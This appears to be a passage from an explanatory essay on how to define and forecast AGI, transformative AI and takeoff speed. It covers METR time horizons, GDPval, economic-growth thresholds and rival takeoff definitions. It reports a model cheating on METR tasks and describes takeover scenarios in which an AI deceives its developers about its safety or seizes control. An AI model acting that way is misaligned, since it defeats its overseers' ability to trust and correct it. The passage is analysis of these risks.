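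The 11.3-hour estimate, which counts cheating as failure, is the most relevant for someone deciding what to delegate, because an employer would also count faked work as failure. But it may underestimate what Sol can do, because Sol might have been able to do some of the tasks it cheated on properly. The horizon therefore depends on whether a model follows instructions as well as on its ability. METR thinks prompts can also affect how much a model cheats, so the same model could get a different horizon with different instructions.

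A forecasting question can deal with this by fixing the rule in advance. It could ask whether METR will publish a 50 percent horizon of at least 167 hours by the end of 2028, on whichever task suite it uses then, with detected cheating counted as failure. The clairvoyant could answer that question, but not when AGI will arrive. The answer would still depend on METR having long enough tasks and catching the cheating.

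### Whose hours, and which tasks?

The horizon depends on whose time METR measures. METR tested models on problems from its own software, which outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix as the code's maintainers did. The models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times. If the same ratio applied elsewhere, a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes would correspond to between 16 minutes and an hour of work for someone who already knows the project. An employer considering replacing experienced staff would care about this shorter range.

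The kind of task matters as much as its length. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. Software can score every task automatically, no task involves dealing with other agents, and few penalize mistakes. METR had itself listed these differences from real work. *The latest AI scaling graph*, an essay on Gary Marcus' blog, praises the care that went into the tasks but rejects human time as a measure of their difficulty.

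A reader of Ngo's post anticipated this objection in 2023. He compared two tasks that might each take a person a month: summarizing a 10,000-page book and designing a strange new kind of laser sensor. He thought AI might soon manage the first, but that the second would require new algorithmic breakthroughs because the person spends the month building concepts that nobody has written down. Ngo agreed that AI wouldn't become able to do all one-month tasks at once, but predicted that it would become able to do them closer together in time than people would otherwise expect.

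The evidence since then is mixed. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether a resource is scarce or the environment changes while the model works. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks. If that holds for work in general, the estimated horizon could be far too high for messy work even if its growth rate is accurate.

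The kind of work matters a lot in OpenAI's data from its own researchers. In the company's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026, agents succeeded at 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. Success rates differed much more between types of task, with 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. The types may also differ in typical length, but knowing the type of task apparently helps more in predicting success than knowing that one task is twice as long as another.

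*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses such data to argue that METR-style charts badly overstate what AI can do at work. Naam estimates that the 80 percent horizon on real tasks is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figures for unclear instructions and broken tools. Extrapolating METR's results gives horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of this gap, perhaps a factor of ten, may come from timing general programmers instead of specialists. The extrapolated horizons are also inferred from other benchmarks, because METR hadn't measured the latest models.

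A constant gap would matter little, since even a factor of 100 is only about seven doublings. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing. The evidence is that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the charts predict. OpenAI's success rates on longer tasks seem more consistent with METR's results. Agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October (35 percent) than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March (23 percent), so the task length they could handle at a given success rate in that range at least doubled in seven months. Both findings could be true if agents are getting better at long tasks faster than they are becoming reliable on short ones.

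The measured horizon also depends on the test setup. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write out their reasoning first. Under this condition, GPT-5.5 had a 50 percent horizon of about three minutes, and the horizon of frontier models had doubled only about once a year since 2019.

### Tests built on paid work

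Tests can also use work that people are paid to do. OpenAI introduced GDPval in September 2025, with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work, and the tasks include writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals compare the AI's result with a human expert's without knowing which is which. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in 47.6 percent of comparisons. Three months later, OpenAI reported 70.9 percent for its GPT-5.2.

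The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It tests AI agents on 240 complete freelance projects, including animated videos, architectural plans and small video games. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at launch, Manus, succeeded at 2.5 percent of the projects.

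By comparison, the curve for Opus 4.5, released a month later, predicts a 38 percent success rate on METR tasks that take 11.5 hours. So around the end of 2025, depending on the test, someone could have said that AI did most professional work about as well as experts, completed a good share of day-long tasks, or completed almost no freelance projects.

These results can all be correct because the tasks differ. GDPval supplies the files a model needs and typically asks for one document, so the model doesn't have to find out what the client wants or manage a long project. A freelance project may need video, sound and 3D models that fit together, and a single corrupted file can ruin it. METR's tasks are long, but they are mostly in software, where a model can run its code and see whether it works. Developers can also train models more easily on software, because they can reward correct solutions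 automatically.

Sampling is another reason the tests disagree. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of "most economically valuable work", so forecasting it in that sense needs a sample like GDPval's, only broader. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields, so they think it is a mistake to sample by occupation when tracking the best models. Their test covers eleven fields, including chip design and quantitative trading, and leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored only 12 percent in November 2026 because the problems chosen were very hard, so the score doesn't measure the share of the economy's work that AI can do.

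### Newman's milestones

Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes about AI, looked for milestones between a benchmark score and "AGI" that were clear, mattered in themselves, and were hard to reach by a fluke. People had treated chess as a proxy for thinking and the bar exam as a proxy for practicing law, and both turned out to be much easier for AI than the skills they stood for. An example of a fluke is the program Racter, which had a book published in 1984 only because readers were curious about a computer's writing. Newman liked Ngo's scale because it avoids such proxies, though he thought it would be difficult to apply.

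One of his own milestones is the share of open tickets (requests for fixes or new features) in public software projects that AI can resolve. An evaluator would pick tickets at random, have the AI write the changes, and count how many the projects' maintainers accept. This measures useful work directly, and the maintainers would judge the code's quality as well as whether it runs.

But the score could fall as AI improves. Suppose a project has 1,000 open tickets and AI can resolve 600 of them, for a score of 60 percent. If the maintainers then have it resolve those 600, only the 400 it can't resolve are left, and the same AI scores zero. Newman considered freezing the list of tickets, but the solutions might end up in the training data of later models, and nobody can hold the maintainers' judgment fixed. The same problem affects another of his proposals, the share of jobs on a freelance site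 that AI can complete.

Some of Newman's other milestones test abilities that METR's suite leaves out. One has an AI replace a personal assistant, so it must remember its employer's preferences and deal with strangers, some of whom will try to trick it into revealing private information. Another has an AI work with a team for months and keep track of what the team has discussed. Newman admits that running a six-month project for every test is impractical, and new models would probably come out before the project ended.

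He also noticed that forecasters had often been too pessimistic about AI on artificial tests but too optimistic about self-driving cars, which have to work on real roads. Cotra's forecast fits the first half of this pattern. If the second half also holds for office work, AI could reach a one-month horizon on METR's chart earlier than forecast, while employers wait years longer for an AI that can do a month of someone's job.

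## What counts as transformative AI, and can economic growth measure it?

Forecasters who find tests of individual tasks too narrow can instead ask how much AI changes the world. Transformative AI (TAI) is the best-known term defined this way. The Institute for Law & AI separates such terms from those based on an AI system's design, how developers might arrive at it, or its dangerous abilities. Forecasters of TAI don't need to choose a list of tasks, but they do need to decide how big a change is big enough and how to tell that AI caused it.

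### Karnofsky's two definitions

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave a short definition and a long one. The short one requires AI that "precipitates" a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. Under the long one, AI has to meet at least one of three conditions:

- *Science.* AI could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
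- *Work.* AI could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of its wages, without help and at roughly the cost of hiring people.
- *AI-based technology.* Surveillance, autonomous weapons or something else built on AI becomes the main driver of such a transition.

Karnofsky admits that the long definition is still far from precise and that neither definition strictly implies the other. Only the work condition contains a number. The other two conditions need hindsight, so a person living in 2030 couldn't tell whether AI had already met them, although a clairvoyant could by reading what historians wrote in 2100.

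Under either definition, a system that reads papers, forms hypotheses and designs experiments might count as TAI because of its effect on science, even if it couldn't manage a restaurant. Karnofsky thought any AGI would probably meet the work condition, so TAI should usually come no later than AGI. He gave TAI at least a 10 percent chance of arriving within 20 years, by 2036.

Most readers took "transformative AI" to mean a smaller change than Open Philanthropy intended. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, blames talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to a much more modest change. He charted six measures of human well-being and power over recorded history, and they changed far more after the Industrial Revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

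People who agree on which revolution to compare AI to can still disagree about how to measure its size. One critic of Karnofsky's later writing pointed out that the world economy nearly tripled between 1760 and 1840, and grew about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020. Computers were essential to much of that later growth, so by this measure existing software might already count as transformative. The best reply is that the Industrial Revolution matters because it changed the trend. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) cites the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who describes it as a phase transition after which the economy followed different rules. Growth since 1940 has mostly continued what that transition began. If this reply is right, AI has to change the rate of growth to count as transformative, however much total growth it produces.

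### Ten times faster

*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020) quotes Ajeya Cotra's definition of TAI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it everywhere it was profitable. The table compares this threshold with two others. Kokotajlo has said he counts growth of about 9 percent a year or more as a noticeable acceleration, and some people date TAI to the first year in which the world economy doubles.

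| Threshold | Growth per year | Doubling time | Size of economy after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trend | 2.8% | 25 years | 1.3 times |
| Noticeable acceleration (Kokotajlo) | 9% | 8 years | 2.4 times |
| Tenfold acceleration (Cotra) | 32% | 2.5 years | 16 times |
| Doubling in a year | 100% | 1 year | 1,024 times |

(Cotra's figure is 32 percent rather than 28 because she divides the doubling time by ten, and growth compounds.)

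Suppose a company builds software that could double the economy in two and a half years, but governments ban it and growth stays at 3 percent. TAI still exists under Cotra's definition, which is based on the assumption that the software is put to profitable use. This assumption keeps laws and slow adoption from affecting whether a system counts. But it also means that nobody can check the answer in the statistics, which don't show what would have happened without the ban.

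Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked Cotra whether a definition based on impact specifies too little about what the program is. She agreed that it is somewhat less concrete, but it let her discuss the stakes without arguing about whether AI will be one program or many, or whether it can love.

Cotra therefore forecast a more specific proxy, the date when somebody could afford the computing power to train a single model that would transform the economy if people deployed many copies of it. She thought TAI might come earlier than this if several specialized models did the job together, or later if developers lacked the right data. A numerical threshold made the target clearer, but most of her uncertainty was about what it would take to reach it. Her estimates of the computing power needed to train such a model spanned about 22 orders of magnitude.

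### Which year's AI gets the credit?

The word "precipitates" in Karnofsky's definition is also ambiguous. In a hypothetical example from Zach Stein-Perlman, the AI of 2025 would take ten years to transform the world if AI made no further progress, and the AI of 2026 would take only one.

Suppose an AI system from 2025 could transform the world by 2035, but a system from 2026 does so first, in 2027. If transformative AI (TAI) means the AI that actually causes the transition, it arrived in 2026. If it means AI capable of causing one, it arrived in 2025 at the latest, and perhaps much earlier, since the AI of 2020 might have managed it in 40 years. Some forecasters think existing AI would eventually transform the world even if progress stopped. By the second definition, they believe TAI is already here.

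A forecaster can avoid the problem by adding a time limit. If AI makes no further progress, only the 2026 system qualifies under a five-year limit, while both systems qualify under a 15-year limit. Cotra comes close to setting such a limit when she tells Filan that a transformative model would double the economy within a couple of years if somebody dropped it into the present-day world. Even with a limit, whether a system qualifies still depends on the rest of the world. The same software might take five years to transform an economy that has plenty of robots and chips, and 15 years to transform one that doesn't.

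Convergence Analysis' *Transformative AI and Scenario Planning for AI X-risk* defends TAI as a milestone because it directs attention to AI's effect on society, and because the term is widely used and well defined. The first reason is good. The claim that the term is well defined is harder to accept, because two careful people could agree on Karnofsky's wording and on every fact about these two systems, and still date TAI to different years.

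### Nuclear weapons, electricity and the Industrial Revolution

Other authors have defined the term even more vaguely. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone collected four definitions of TAI, including one from Allan Dafoe, who requires radical changes in "welfare, wealth or power" without saying what counts as radical. Michael Horowitz uses the term for AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence, so an ordinary chatbot qualifies whether or not it has transformative effects.

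Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone separate three sizes of change. All three have to be "practically irreversible", meaning that even a motivated group with the necessary knowledge and resources could not undo them. But irreversible changes can be trivial. The QWERTY keyboard has lasted since the 1870s, although many people consider its layout inferior. So the sizes also depend on how much of life a change affects (its breadth) and how large it is (its extremity).

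| Level | What changes | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | One domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative AI | Most important aspects of life, with a broad rise in productivity | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative AI | The measures of human progress themselves, such as health and income | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

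They thought existing AI could be narrowly transformative if people used it more widely. For example, mass surveillance might permanently strengthen authoritarian governments, and swarms of armed drones might change war as nuclear weapons did. For the middle level, they suggested that people might operate machines through ordinary language. Radical transformation would probably need systems that could do most economically relevant tasks, either as one program or as many separate services.

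The levels are useful, but their names created a new ambiguity. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use "*radically* transformative AI" for what Karnofsky calls transformative AI, and plain "transformative AI" for AI that brings change on the scale of electricity. Someone who forecasts "TAI by 2036" could mean either, much as two surveys used HLMI for different events.

All three definitions also refer to the *potential* for change, because nobody can know in advance what a technology will do. A surveillance system might therefore count as narrowly transformative even if no government bought it. The comparison at the top level is loose, since no single technology has clearly caused a change that large. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone reply that AI may be more like a method that produces a cluster of technologies than like a single technology.

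### PASTA: naming the cause instead of the effect

Karnofsky later described one route to transformation, PASTA ("Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement"), in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*. PASTA is AI that can do essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. It can be one system or a collection, with some systems writing papers, others checking them for errors, and others allocating the work.

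Karnofsky chose science because he thinks the shortage of human minds limits how fast technology advances. Computers help researchers a great deal, but people still have to supply the ideas, and the human population grows slowly. PASTA would remove that limit. It would find cheaper ways to run more copies of itself, and those copies would have more ideas, so progress could keep speeding up. PASTA would not need every human ability, so he hoped the concept would avoid some of the arguments over AGI.

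People can look for a mechanism before the outcome it is meant to produce arrives. Observers could check today how much of a research project AI can do, while growth statistics would show the result only later. But the definition of PASTA doesn't specify how large the speed-up must be. The critic who compared 1760 with 1940 also noted that machines already do calculations, simulations and illustrations that once took up much of a scientist's time. Automation might keep rising gradually, from 90 to 99 percent of the work over many years, without any explosion.

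Arithmetic explains why Karnofsky expects automating the last few percent of the work to matter most. If a project takes 100 days of human work, done in sequence, and an AI finishes its share instantly, the project takes ten days when the AI does 90 percent and one day when it does 99 percent. People stop limiting the speed only when the AI does 100 percent, which supports his view that full automation would differ from everything before it. However, automating human work doesn't remove the time experiments take. If the project also includes 30 days of waiting for cells to grow, automating all the human work shortens it from 130 days to 30.

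Karnofsky put the chance of developing AI of roughly this kind at more than 10 percent by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060, and about two-thirds by 2100. He has conceded to the critic that TAI is too vague to use in a question for professional forecasters, but he keeps the term because he hasn't found a better way to refer to something he considers important.

### The point of no return

Kokotajlo thinks people worried about catastrophe should not base their forecasts on economic growth, even though it is quantifiable. He argues that they should care most about the point of no return, when they lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. This might happen when a dangerous system takes control, or years earlier, when its developers commit to a faulty safety method. He considers Cotra's definition much better than one that requires the economy to double in a year, but he objects to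 both because growth may accelerate only after the point of no return.

He reasons that faster growth and the loss of control would both be effects of AI, and each would come some time after AI gained the necessary abilities. They would arrive together only if they needed similar abilities and had similar delays. In an invented example, a developer finishes a system in January 2030 that could either seize political power or automate much of the economy. Taking power needs 18 months, while building the factories and robots to automate the economy needs five years. The point of no return then comes in mid-2031, three and a half years before growth picks up in early 2035, so growth comes too late to serve as a warning.

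Kokotajlo gives several reasons to think that control might go first:

- Winning at politics or war may be easier for AI than doing the huge variety of jobs in an economy.
- One AI that costs a million dollars a day could advise a political faction, whereas automating ordinary jobs requires AI that is cheaper than the workers.
- A new product needs testing, factories and customers, and established firms resist it. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in about two years.
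- Rival governments might keep their best AI secret, so that it never reaches the market.
- AI that is good at persuasion might damage public debate so badly that people can no longer agree on safeguards.

If a dangerous AI's developers already believed it was safe, it might only have to keep them believing that while its influence grew, rather than conquer anything.

Kokotajlo also argues from history. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth didn't take off until the 1800s. Many peoples outside Europe had passed the point of no return before it could have been seen in world output.

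A good objection to this example is that an observer who watched the leading country instead of the whole world would have noticed something unusual happening. Britain's population grew by about 0.14 percent a year between 1000 and 1500, which was already fast for the time, and by 0.39 percent a year between 1500 and 1700. Kokotajlo accepted that the precedent supported his argument less than he had thought, and that output in the most advanced countries is a better indicator than gross world product. He thinks the share prices of AI companies are an even better indicator, though still not a good one.

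Paul Christiano, who defines takeoff speed by economic growth, still expects growth to accelerate before the point of no return. According to Kokotajlo, one of Christiano's reasons is that companies may be able to develop and sell AI products much faster than earlier technologies, so that AI affects the economy before substantially better systems appear. They disagree about how long the two delays will be. Historical evidence can't settle this, because no earlier technology helped with its own rollout.

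### Why keep growth at all?

Growth has advantages over the point of no return. Governments publish growth figures, and many agencies, banks and companies work with them, so a developer would find it much harder to fake a world growth rate of 30 percent than to choose a flattering benchmark. Growth is also connected to things most people care about, such as wages, pensions and tax revenue. A finance ministry planning for the 2040s has good reason to ask about growth even if Kokotajlo is right about catastrophe.

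The point of no return, by contrast, might pass without anyone noticing. Stein-Perlman objects that people may lose their influence gradually instead of on one day, and that forecasting the loss means forecasting narrower events anyway. The clairvoyant could also see everything that happened after 2031 and still not know whether a determined effort in 2032 would have changed the outcome.

The better measure depends on how the answer will be used. Growth suits questions about prosperity, but it is a poor warning sign for loss of control because it may rise late or not at all. Kokotajlo particularly objects to the argument that TAI must be more than five years away because AI would otherwise be raising world growth by now. That argument assumes a short delay between AI's ability and its effect on growth, and people disagree about how long that delay would be.

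### Ten times cheaper or ten thousand times?

Output statistics also work poorly for goods that become extremely cheap. For example, an economy might produce only software and haircuts, and spend half its income on each. AI could then cut the price of software by a factor of either 10 or 10,000, while the price of haircuts stays the same.

The effect on output depends on how people respond. If they want software and haircuts in fixed proportions, output rises by a factor of

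1 / (s/k + 1 − s)

where s is the share of spending that went to software and k is how many times cheaper it became. If people instead keep spending half their income on software, however cheap it gets, and statisticians keep updating their weights, output rises by a factor of k^s.

| Price of software | Cost of what $100 used to buy | Output, fixed proportions | Output, half of spending on each |
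|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times cheaper | $55.00 | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 10,000 times cheaper | $50.01 | 2.0 times | 100 times |

In the fixed-proportions column, a further thousandfold fall in the price of software raises output by only about 10 percent, because haircuts now account for nearly the whole cost and AI has not made them cheaper. Real behavior lies between the two columns. But few people want 10,000 times as much software, so they will probably spend a smaller share of their income on it as the price falls, which moves the result toward the lower figures.

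The lower figures may be correct, since someone who can't get more haircuts may really be only twice as well off. But the figures would badly mislead anyone who wanted to know how powerful software had become, because they are nearly the same for two very different technologies.

The same formula shows how demanding Cotra's threshold is. Suppose AI made half of everything people buy almost free over ten years, while the other half improved at the usual rate. If people kept consuming the two halves in fixed proportions, output would double on top of its normal growth. Total growth would be about 10 percent a year, which is far above the usual rate but only about a third of the 32 percent that Cotra's definition requires. For the economy to keep doubling every two and a half years, AI would have to transform the slower half as well.

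Some gains don't appear in output at all. When a family stops buying encyclopedias because a free website is better, measured spending falls. Similarly, if an AI company's systems design and build equipment for the company's own secret use, statisticians may have no sale to record.

### Is any effect visible yet?

World output is still growing at roughly 3 percent a year, so AI has not produced the acceleration that Cotra or Kokotajlo describes. An effect of a fraction of a percentage point would be very hard to see amid swings like those of 2020 and 2021, when world output fell by about 3 percent because of the pandemic and then rose by about 6 percent. Even a trillion dollars of annual AI revenue would equal only about 1 percent of world output. If companies took five years to reach that level, the revenue would add at most about 0.2 percentage points to growth each year.

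A visible rise in output could mislead people too. Output includes investment, so building data centers raises it in the countries that make the chips and do the construction, even if the AI never does anything useful. Measuring the effect of AI's own work would require separating it from the effect of this investment.

The lack of a visible effect doesn't tell us much about how large the eventual one will be. Productivity gains can lag behind adoption, as they did with factory electrification, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that these gains often depend on further inventions. Adopting such a technology can even slow growth at first, while firms pay to reorganize. The early statistics could therefore look much the same for an AI on the scale of electricity and an AI that disappoints. Radically transformative AI should eventually look different from both, but if Kokotajlo is right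 about the delays, the difference might appear in the statistics only after the most important decisions had been made.

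## What have people meant by fast and slow takeoff?

A forecast of takeoff speed needs a start, an end and a unit, and people have chosen all three differently. Matthew Barnett catalogued definitions in 2020 because people who argued for "slow" or "fast" takeoff, when he asked them, often meant something quite different from what he had assumed.

Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* lists several reasons why takeoff speed matters. In a faster takeoff, people have less time to notice clear evidence of danger and to do safety research on systems that resemble the dangerous ones. AI also has less time to spread around the world, so one company or country is more likely to get far ahead of the others. But each of these effects depends on the length of a different period.

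### One project or the whole economy?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated takeoff in 2008. Yudkowsky expected a "hard takeoff", or "foom". It starts when a single AI becomes good enough to improve its own design. The improved version is better at making improvements, so the process repeats until the AI is beyond the rest of the world's ability to control it. (He later said that self-improvement wasn't strictly necessary.)

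Hanson thought it unlikely that one project would get so far ahead, and expected AI to spread through the economy as electricity did. People often call this the "slow" view. Yet Hanson also argued that machine intelligence could make the economy double within months, and an economy that doubles every three months grows 16-fold in a year. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether the growth would happen within one project or across the economy.

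Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) classifies takeoffs by how long they last. A takeoff starts when a system reaches roughly human level and ends when its intelligence is "vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal". In Kokotajlo's summary for AI Impacts, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one takes minutes to days. Time is a clear unit, but identifying when a takeoff starts raises all the problems of defining AGI.

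### Christiano's doubling rule

Paul Christiano proposed a rule in 2018 that avoids the words "human level". Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, and fast otherwise. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, so even in a slow takeoff the world economy would grow far faster than it has in modern times.

A simple model shows how the rule works. Human output stays constant at 1, and AI output starts close to zero and multiplies by a fixed factor g every year. If AI output is a, total output doubles over the next year when

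1 + g·a = 2(1 + a), or a = 1 / (g − 2)

Suppose g is 2.5. The first one-year doubling then begins when AI output reaches 2, because over the next year AI output rises from 2 to 5 and total output rises from 3 to 6. Four years earlier, AI output was only 0.05 and total output was 1.05. Total output therefore grew 2.85-fold in those four years, so the takeoff is slow.

| AI output multiplies each year by | AI output when the first one-year doubling begins | Growth in total output over the previous four years | Takeoff |
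|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Never happens | | Neither |
| 2.5 | 2 | 2.85-fold | Slow |
| 2.9 | 1.11 | 2.08-fold | Slow |
| 3.1 | 0.91 | 1.89-fold | Fast |
| 5 | 0.33 | 1.33-fold | Fast |

The boundary lies at about 2.97, so takeoff is slow at 2.9 and fast at 3.1, although people living through the two would hardly notice a difference. If AI output only doubles each year, total output never quite doubles in a year. Barnett calls the belief that growth will never become very rapid "no takeoff", and notes that it is compatible with superintelligence eventually being built.

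In the model, AI output adds to human output. Christiano expects people and AI to produce more together than the sum of what each could produce alone, which would make takeoff slower. When he proposed the rule, he gave fast takeoff a 30 percent chance. He later raised this to between 40 and 50 percent, but put nearly all of that probability on futures close to the boundary between fast and slow. He also thought some reasonable measures of output would show a fast takeoff and others a slow one, depending on how much they value AI's work on AI research.

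Davidson replaces the boundary with the ratio of each economic doubling time to the next. If the doubling time falls from 24 years to 8, then to 2 and then to 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. He calls a ratio of 4 or more fast and a ratio of 2 or less slow. His best guess is that a couple of the ratios will be 3 or 4 before they settle slightly below 2, but he puts the chance of a ratio above 8 at more than 20 percent.

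### Has output ever taken off fast?

AI Impacts checked whether world output had ever doubled without an earlier doubling that took at most four times as long. Kokotajlo reports two apparent cases. Output doubled in the thousand years between 4000 and 3000 BC, and had never before doubled within 4,000 years. The same pattern probably also occurred between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. At the growth rate estimated for the end of the preceding period, a doubling would have taken around 45,000 years. This second case is less certain because the records are so sparse.

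So by Christiano's rule even the Industrial Revolution was slow, which is consistent with Davidson's figures. Between 1100 and 1913, each doubling of world output took between a half and a third as long as the previous one, and each of the five doublings since then took more than half as long as the one before.

Nothing like a fast takeoff has happened in 5,000 years, which is some evidence against one. But the record contains very few accelerations of any size, and agriculture, the one most like a new way of producing nearly everything, probably breaks the pattern.

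### Shares, tasks and years of progress

Tobias Baumann judges takeoff speed by how quickly autonomous AI systems' share of the world's economic activity grows. This makes a threshold such as "human level" unnecessary, which is useful because he expects AI to surpass people in some domains long before others.

In the model above, AI's share goes from 10 percent to 90 percent in 4.8 years when AI output multiplies by 2.5 each year, and in 2.7 years when it multiplies by 5. Nothing special happens at 2.97. Baumann also allows time to be measured as economic time, which adjusts for how fast the economy is growing, or political time, which adjusts for the pace of social change. Two calendar years could be enough for a parliament in a calm period but far too short when everything else is changing.

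Davidson distinguishes a takeoff in AI's capabilities from a takeoff in its impact. His main measure concerns capabilities, and runs from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. Three details make this more exact than it sounds:

- He weights each task by how much people earned doing it in 2020, so an hour of surgery counts for more than an hour of filing.
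- AI can "readily" do a task only if adapting the workflow would be profitable and organizations could finish within a year if they made it a priority.
- There has to be enough computing power to replace all the people doing those tasks. A single brilliant system that nobody can afford to copy doesn't count.

He leaves out the cost of running the AI because he estimates that a chip-based equivalent of a human brain would already cost only about $10 an hour. That figure depends on a very uncertain estimate of how much computation a brain does. He also concedes that AI might be expensive when it first becomes able to do a task.

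Davidson chose to measure capabilities partly because output may not rise in step with them. One reason is the delays that affect growth statistics. Another is that thinking can't replace physical capital. In his economic model, unlimited cognitive labor would raise output only about fourfold if technology and the stock of machines and buildings stayed fixed. The disadvantage is that nobody can directly observe his measure, the share of cognitive tasks AI could readily automate. Davidson acknowledges this, and uses the measure because he can calculate it in his model.

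Ajeya Cotra measures takeoff by how fast physical technology advances. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, her baseline is the average pace of progress over the last 20 years in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She then supposes that AI automates all the intellectual work of scientists in these fields in 2028, and asks how many years of progress at the baseline pace the fields would make in each calendar year.

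On the fast view, physical technology barely changes while AI improves itself inside computers. Physical technology then advances by centuries within months or even days. On the slow view, AI can't improve itself that quickly until robots and factories also help to build chips and power plants, so outsiders see signs of acceleration earlier. The world still comes to resemble science fiction within years. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the risk of extinction expect no takeoff at all, and think AI will speed up research modestly or only maintain its old pace.

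The measure is useful for questions about power. Suppose one country's AI is six months ahead of its rival's. The country's weapons would be about a year ahead by the old standard if physical technology advances at twice the old pace, and about 500 years ahead if it advances at 1,000 times that pace. A forecasting question would still need a rule for combining progress in different technologies, because batteries might advance by ten years while spacecraft advance by two.

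### One future that is both fast and slow

Suppose that in January 2030 a company finishes an AI that matches people at all cognitive tasks. The AI improves itself, and three days later it far exceeds humanity's combined intelligence. The company cooperates with its government, which lets the rest of the economy use only weaker versions. Factories and robots also take time to build. World output doubles between 2031 and 2035, and doubles within a single year for the first time in 2037.

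| Definition | What happens | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | One system leaves everyone else behind | Hard |
| Bostrom | Human level to superintelligence in three days | Fast |
| Christiano | A four-year doubling comes before the first one-year doubling | Slow |
| Baumann | AI's share of the economy rises from 10 to 90 percent between 2031 and 2039 | Fairly soft |
| Davidson | AI could automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks in 2026 and all of them in 2030 | Four years |
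| Cotra | Physical technology advances at three times its old pace in the early 2030s | Slow |

Somebody who predicted a fast takeoff and somebody who predicted a slow one could both claim to have been right.

Conversely, Davidson notes that takeoff can be slow in capabilities but extremely fast in impact. AI might improve gradually for decades while regulations keep it from having almost any economic effect, until a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with people's) suddenly takes control by force.

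### "Slow" takeoff can arrive sooner

Raymond Arnold, who works on the forum LessWrong, long assumed that a slow takeoff was one that took more calendar time. He now thinks people should stop using "slow" for what Christiano meant, which is closer to "smooth". A smooth takeoff might well bring powerful AI *earlier*, because moderately capable systems would already be helping to build better ones. In a sharp takeoff, AI contributes little to AI research until near the end.

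For example, suppose AGI needs another 20 years of research at the human pace, starting in January 2026. If AI doesn't help, AGI arrives in 2046. If AI doubles the pace of research after five years and quadruples it after ten, the first ten years produce 15 years' worth of progress, and the remaining five years' worth takes 15 months. People call this a slow takeoff, but AGI arrives in 2037, nine years earlier than it would without AI's help.

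Davidson makes the same point, but only where the amount of work needed to reach AGI is fixed. In practice, people who expect a smooth takeoff often also think more work remains. Christiano is one of them, though his 2018 essay has a section headed "Slower takeoff means faster progress". In an online exchange about the essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous. He said that people who expect a slow takeoff usually think AI will transform the world further from today, even if they think it will do so longer before superintelligence. So a listener can't tell from "slow" alone whether to expect powerful AI early or late.

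Arnold worries that policymakers will take "slow takeoff" to mean that they have plenty of time. He suggests "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", instead. Readers pointed out that these words have problems too, since a takeoff could be smooth and still be over within a year. If transformative AI needed 3 × 10³³ calculations to train and superintelligence needed 10³⁴, a developer that steadily scaled up its training might go from one to the other within that year without any jump. Barnett's preferred term, "continuous", met a similar objection, because a mathematically continuous curve can be almost vertical.

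Another reader said that one person's "slow" is more than ten years and another's is more than six months, so any pair of opposites leaves out most of what matters. He prefers to name a start and an end and say how long it will take to get from one to the other. The interval he cares about most starts when senior government officials realize how important AI is and ends when a group of AI systems could take over the world if it wanted to. He admits that both ends are vague, but the interval matters because governments could take unprecedented action during it.

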